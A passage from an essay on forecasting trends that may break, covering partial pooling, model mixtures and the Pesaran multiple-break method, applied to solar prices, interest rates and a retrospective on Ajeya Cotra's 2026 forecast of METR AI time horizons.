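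Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year, and estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They did this without a theory of what might end the trend. They based the forecast on 33 years of solar prices and used other technologies only to estimate how much shocks persist, by matching the errors of past forecasts. Those errors already include the effect of ordinary breaks, so a forecaster who uses this method and adds a separate term for breaks may count them twice. For AI, the extra term should cover only the kinds of breaks that other technologies don't have.

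### Learning about one regime from the others

Full pooling treats all regimes as identical, and separate estimates treat them as unrelated. Partial pooling lets each regime have its own growth rate but assumes that all the rates come from one distribution, with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of ω. If the current regime has averaged ḡ over n years, the best estimate of its growth rate is:

k × ḡ + (1 − k) × μ, where k = ω² / (ω² + σ²/n)

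The weight k depends on how much the regimes differ and on how long the current one has lasted. If ω is zero, k is zero and the forecaster pools everything. If ω is very large, k is close to 1 and the other regimes barely affect the estimate. Suppose earlier regimes averaged 1.7 doublings a year with a spread (ω) of 0.7, and the current one has averaged 3 over its first two years. With σ at 0.5, k is about 0.8 and the estimate is 2.74 doublings a year. After one year, k would have been 0.66.

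Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) built a full version of this method in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*. They estimate the common distribution from past regimes, along with the chance that the current regime will end before the forecast date. If it does end, they draw the next regime's parameters from the common distribution. The forecast averages over all these possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Forecasts further ahead depend less on the current regime.

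They tried the method on the interest rate that the US government pays on three-month loans. They found six breaks, and therefore seven regimes, in the data from 1947 to 1997. Over the next five years, their forecasts had a typical error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for an equation estimated on the whole record and 2.00 for one estimated on only the last five years. For this series, partial pooling was clearly better than either ignoring the breaks or discarding everything but recent data.

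The test is weaker evidence than 60 monthly forecasts would suggest, because Pesaran and colleagues made all of them from the same starting point, December 1997. Most of the advantage came from one event, the fall in interest rates after 2000, which only their method allowed for. A test from another date might have shown a much smaller advantage.

There are far fewer regimes to learn from in world growth. Robin Hanson's forecast of the next growth mode is based on only two or three past transitions, so the common distribution in his case is largely guesswork.

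### Choosing λ and τ from one or two breaks

Suppose a forecaster has seen one break in six years. The obvious estimate of λ is one-sixth, or about 0.17 a year, but one event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. A standard weak prior gives an average estimate of 0.25, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 0.65. In the three-year example, the standard deviation is 1.2 doublings at the low end of that range and 2.6 at the high end.

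λ can be above zero even if the record contains no breaks. If breaks came once every two years on average, a six-year record would still have a 5% chance of containing none.

The size of a typical break is even harder to estimate. METR's time horizon grew by about 1.7 doublings a year on the long-run trend and by 3.1 after the start of 2024, a change of 1.4. If changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ, one change of 1.4 is compatible with any τ from 0.7 to 22. A τ of 22 is absurd, but we can only rule it out with outside knowledge.

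Some of that knowledge can come from computing prices. Nordhaus's estimates for the years since 1945 imply that the price halved between 0.3 and 1.1 times a year, depending on the decade, and that this rate typically changed by about 0.4 halvings a year from one decade to the next. If each decade brings one such change, λτ² is about 0.015. That is less than a tenth of the 0.2 in the example, and at three years it would make almost no difference.

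A forecaster can carry over the size of past changes in growth either in doublings or as a share of the growth rate. Computing prices changed pace by a little over half their average rate. The same proportional change in a trend of three doublings a year would be about 1.7 doublings a year, which puts λτ² at 0.28, slightly above the example. The proportional version seems more plausible to me for AI, since noise also rises with the rate of improvement in Farmer and Lafond's data. However, Nordhaus's decades are only a convenient division, and some of the differences between them must be noise.

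With so little evidence, priors affect the result even in a good dataset. Pesaran and colleagues had seven regimes and found their estimates insensitive to most of their starting assumptions, except for a setting that controls how much regimes may differ. When they set it too low, the estimates for all the regimes bunched around the common average. A forecaster with two regimes should therefore publish the result for several values of λ and τ. If the conclusion changes across reasonable values, the data are not sufficient to establish it.

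### Mixing models instead of choosing one

A possible break in the past creates a different problem, because the forecaster doesn't know which growth rate is the current one. One model may say that the fast trend is real and another that it is a temporary run of luck. Instead of choosing between them, a forecaster can give each model a probability. If model i has probability pᵢ, mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, the combined forecast has:

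mean m = Σ pᵢ × mᵢ

variance = Σ pᵢ × vᵢ + Σ pᵢ × (mᵢ − m)²

The last term is the disagreement between the models. Forecasters leave it out when they pick the best-fitting model and report only that model's error.

Suppose growth is either 1.7 or 3.1 doublings a year, with equal probability. Three years ahead, the two forecasts differ by 4.2 doublings, which adds 4.4 to the variance. Future breaks added only 1.8 in the earlier example. So uncertainty about whether the last break was real can matter more than the possibility of another. The variance from the difference between forecasts grows with h² and the break term with h³, so future breaks eventually matter more, but only after about seven years in this example.

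Mixtures often have two peaks, and the average can fall between them at a value that is unlikely under both models. The forecaster should then show both peaks. If a mixture combines a hyperbola and an exponential, its mean is infinite after the hyperbola's explosion date, because the hyperbola gives an infinite value from then on, but medians and other percentiles still work.

A forecaster can weight the models by how well each predicted data that wasn't used to fit it, or by a calculation like the one Pesaran and colleagues used. They gave 82% of the weight to a model with six breaks and 18% to one with seven, and the combined forecast was almost identical to the six-break model's. Combining forecasts helps most when the models fit the past about equally well but predict different futures, as Hanson's two models of world output do.

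A mixture can't include a model that nobody has thought of. If all the candidates are straight lines with different slopes, the combined range will be too narrow whenever growth bends. That is a reason to allow for future breaks within each model as well as mixing the models.

### When the centre should move

In the variance formula, breaks are as likely to speed growth up as to slow it down, so they widen the forecast without moving its median. This is the right default for a forecaster who knows that trends change but has no idea in which direction. If the average break changes growth by m doublings a year instead of zero, the mean forecast moves by:

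λ × m × h² / 2

With λ at 0.2 and m at 0.5, the mean moves by 0.05 doublings at one year and by 0.45 doublings, a factor of about 1.4, at three. Even the three-year shift is small compared with a standard deviation of 1.71 doublings. The extra width therefore matters more than the shift, unless the forecaster has strong evidence about the direction of breaks.

The best evidence that a trend will break is a known limit on one of its causes. For example, training runs will probably stop getting longer around 2027, so a forecaster should lower the central estimate in a compute forecast from that date, as well as widen its range.

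*METR Time Horizons*, from February 2026, applies similar reasoning to capabilities. It estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If growth returned to threefold after one year, the total over two years would be thirtyfold instead of a hundredfold. But in November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which shows no slowdown yet, so a forecaster who had moved the whole forecast to the slower path at the start of the year would have been wrong. Spreading the probability of a slowdown over several years would have been safer.

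Partial pooling can also move the centre of a forecast. In the earlier example, the current regime grows by an estimated 2.74 doublings a year and the average regime by 1.7. If the current regime has a 20% chance of ending each year and the next one comes from the common distribution, expected growth over three years is 7.4 doublings, compared with 8.2 if the current regime lasts. This drop depends entirely on the assumption that a new regime's growth will be pulled towards the average of past regimes. In Hanson's view of history, each regime grows faster than the last, so the centre should move up instead.

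The record of computing prices doesn't settle which view is better. The pace slowed from one decade to the next in four of the five cases since 1945, but the one acceleration was larger than all the slowdowns combined. With evidence this mixed, a forecaster needs a reason to prefer one view that is based on the causes of growth, such as a limit on spending or measured help from AI researchers.

Widening the range of doublings in a forecast also raises the mean of the quantity, even if the median stays the same. This is because a gain of two doublings multiplies the quantity by four, while a loss of two doublings removes only three-quarters of it. For this reason, Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost. People who report an expected value should say so, because much of it can come from a few extreme outcomes.

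### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too low, and she described how she had arrived at it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

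Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised the result slightly because recent progress seemed faster. The table shows what different periods of data would have predicted. She also noticed that the five-hour figure came from a model released on 24 November 2025, so the trends should have started from that date, not January.

| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | End of 2026, counting from January | End of 2026, counting from the release date |
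|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Under the pooling rule, the years before 2024 should not be given the same weight as the later years. Growth was about 1.6 doublings a year before the break and about 3.1 after it, a difference of 1.5. With five years before the break, two years after it and yearly noise (σ) of 0.5 doublings, equal pooling makes sense only if the difference is no more than 0.42. The noise would have to be about 1.8 doublings to justify equal pooling here. Since the break was visible in the data before she made the forecast, she should have moved the centre of the forecast most of the way to the faster trend.

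Cotra goes further, saying she would probably have done better to use only the previous year. The rule doesn't clearly support that, because the two trends imply growth of about 2.8 doublings in 2024 and 3.4 in 2025, and the difference of 0.7 is almost exactly the limit for one year of data on each side. The evidence was even less clear in August 2025, when ryan_greenblatt judged progress that year to be somewhat faster than the historical rate "but not much faster".

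By late November the longest horizon was about a working week (roughly 40 hours), according to Faisal. That is at Cotra's 80th percentile and close to the trend for 2024 and 2025. The comparison is approximate because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and the year was not over. A result at the 80th percentile or above should happen one time in five, so this result alone wouldn't prove the forecast was bad.

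Her range was also wide enough. The gap between 15 and 40 hours corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, more than the 0.60 that the variance formula gives at one year with breaks included. Her median lies about two-fifths of the way from the slow trend to the trend since 2024 on a logarithmic scale, so it resembles a mixture with a 40% weight on the faster trend. Such a mixture has a standard deviation of about 0.9, close to hers. The problem was the weight, which a wider range would not have corrected.

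Cotra changed her mind because of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. METR first put the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected a bug in early March and lowered the estimate to about 12. The trend since 2024 predicted about 8.3 hours for that date and the long-run trend about 6.8, but the measurement's very wide 95% range includes both. Taken alone, the measurement should have raised the odds in favour of the faster trend by a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.7, depending on how one treats the lopsided range. Cotra had other evidence too. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, though only five of those 19 had measured human times. AI agents had also written a browser and a compiler that would have taken people weeks or months.

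In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The 2025 trend gives about that figure from a starting point of 12 hours, but only about 70 hours from a starting point of 8.3. An error in the starting level carries through the whole forecast, so a noisy new measurement should move the starting point only part of the way toward the new value. Based on the figures from November, the January forecast was too low and the March one looks too high.

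Cotra also had a causal reason to expect a higher number. Long projects can usually be broken into shorter tasks, so an AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage projects of almost any length by dividing them among many agents. If so, the time horizon could start to grow faster than exponentially even if underlying progress continued at the same pace. This is a good reason to give some weight to a model with faster-than-exponential growth, but the doubling time in November was no shorter than in 2025.

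The level of the time horizon is also uncertain because METR's estimates of how long tasks take people may be wrong. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in these times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That is twice the standard deviation of a one-year forecast in the earlier example. The error matters little when predicting METR's next published figure, which would contain it too. A forecast of how long a task an AI can really do should include it in the range, and at one year it would matter far more than the risk of a break.
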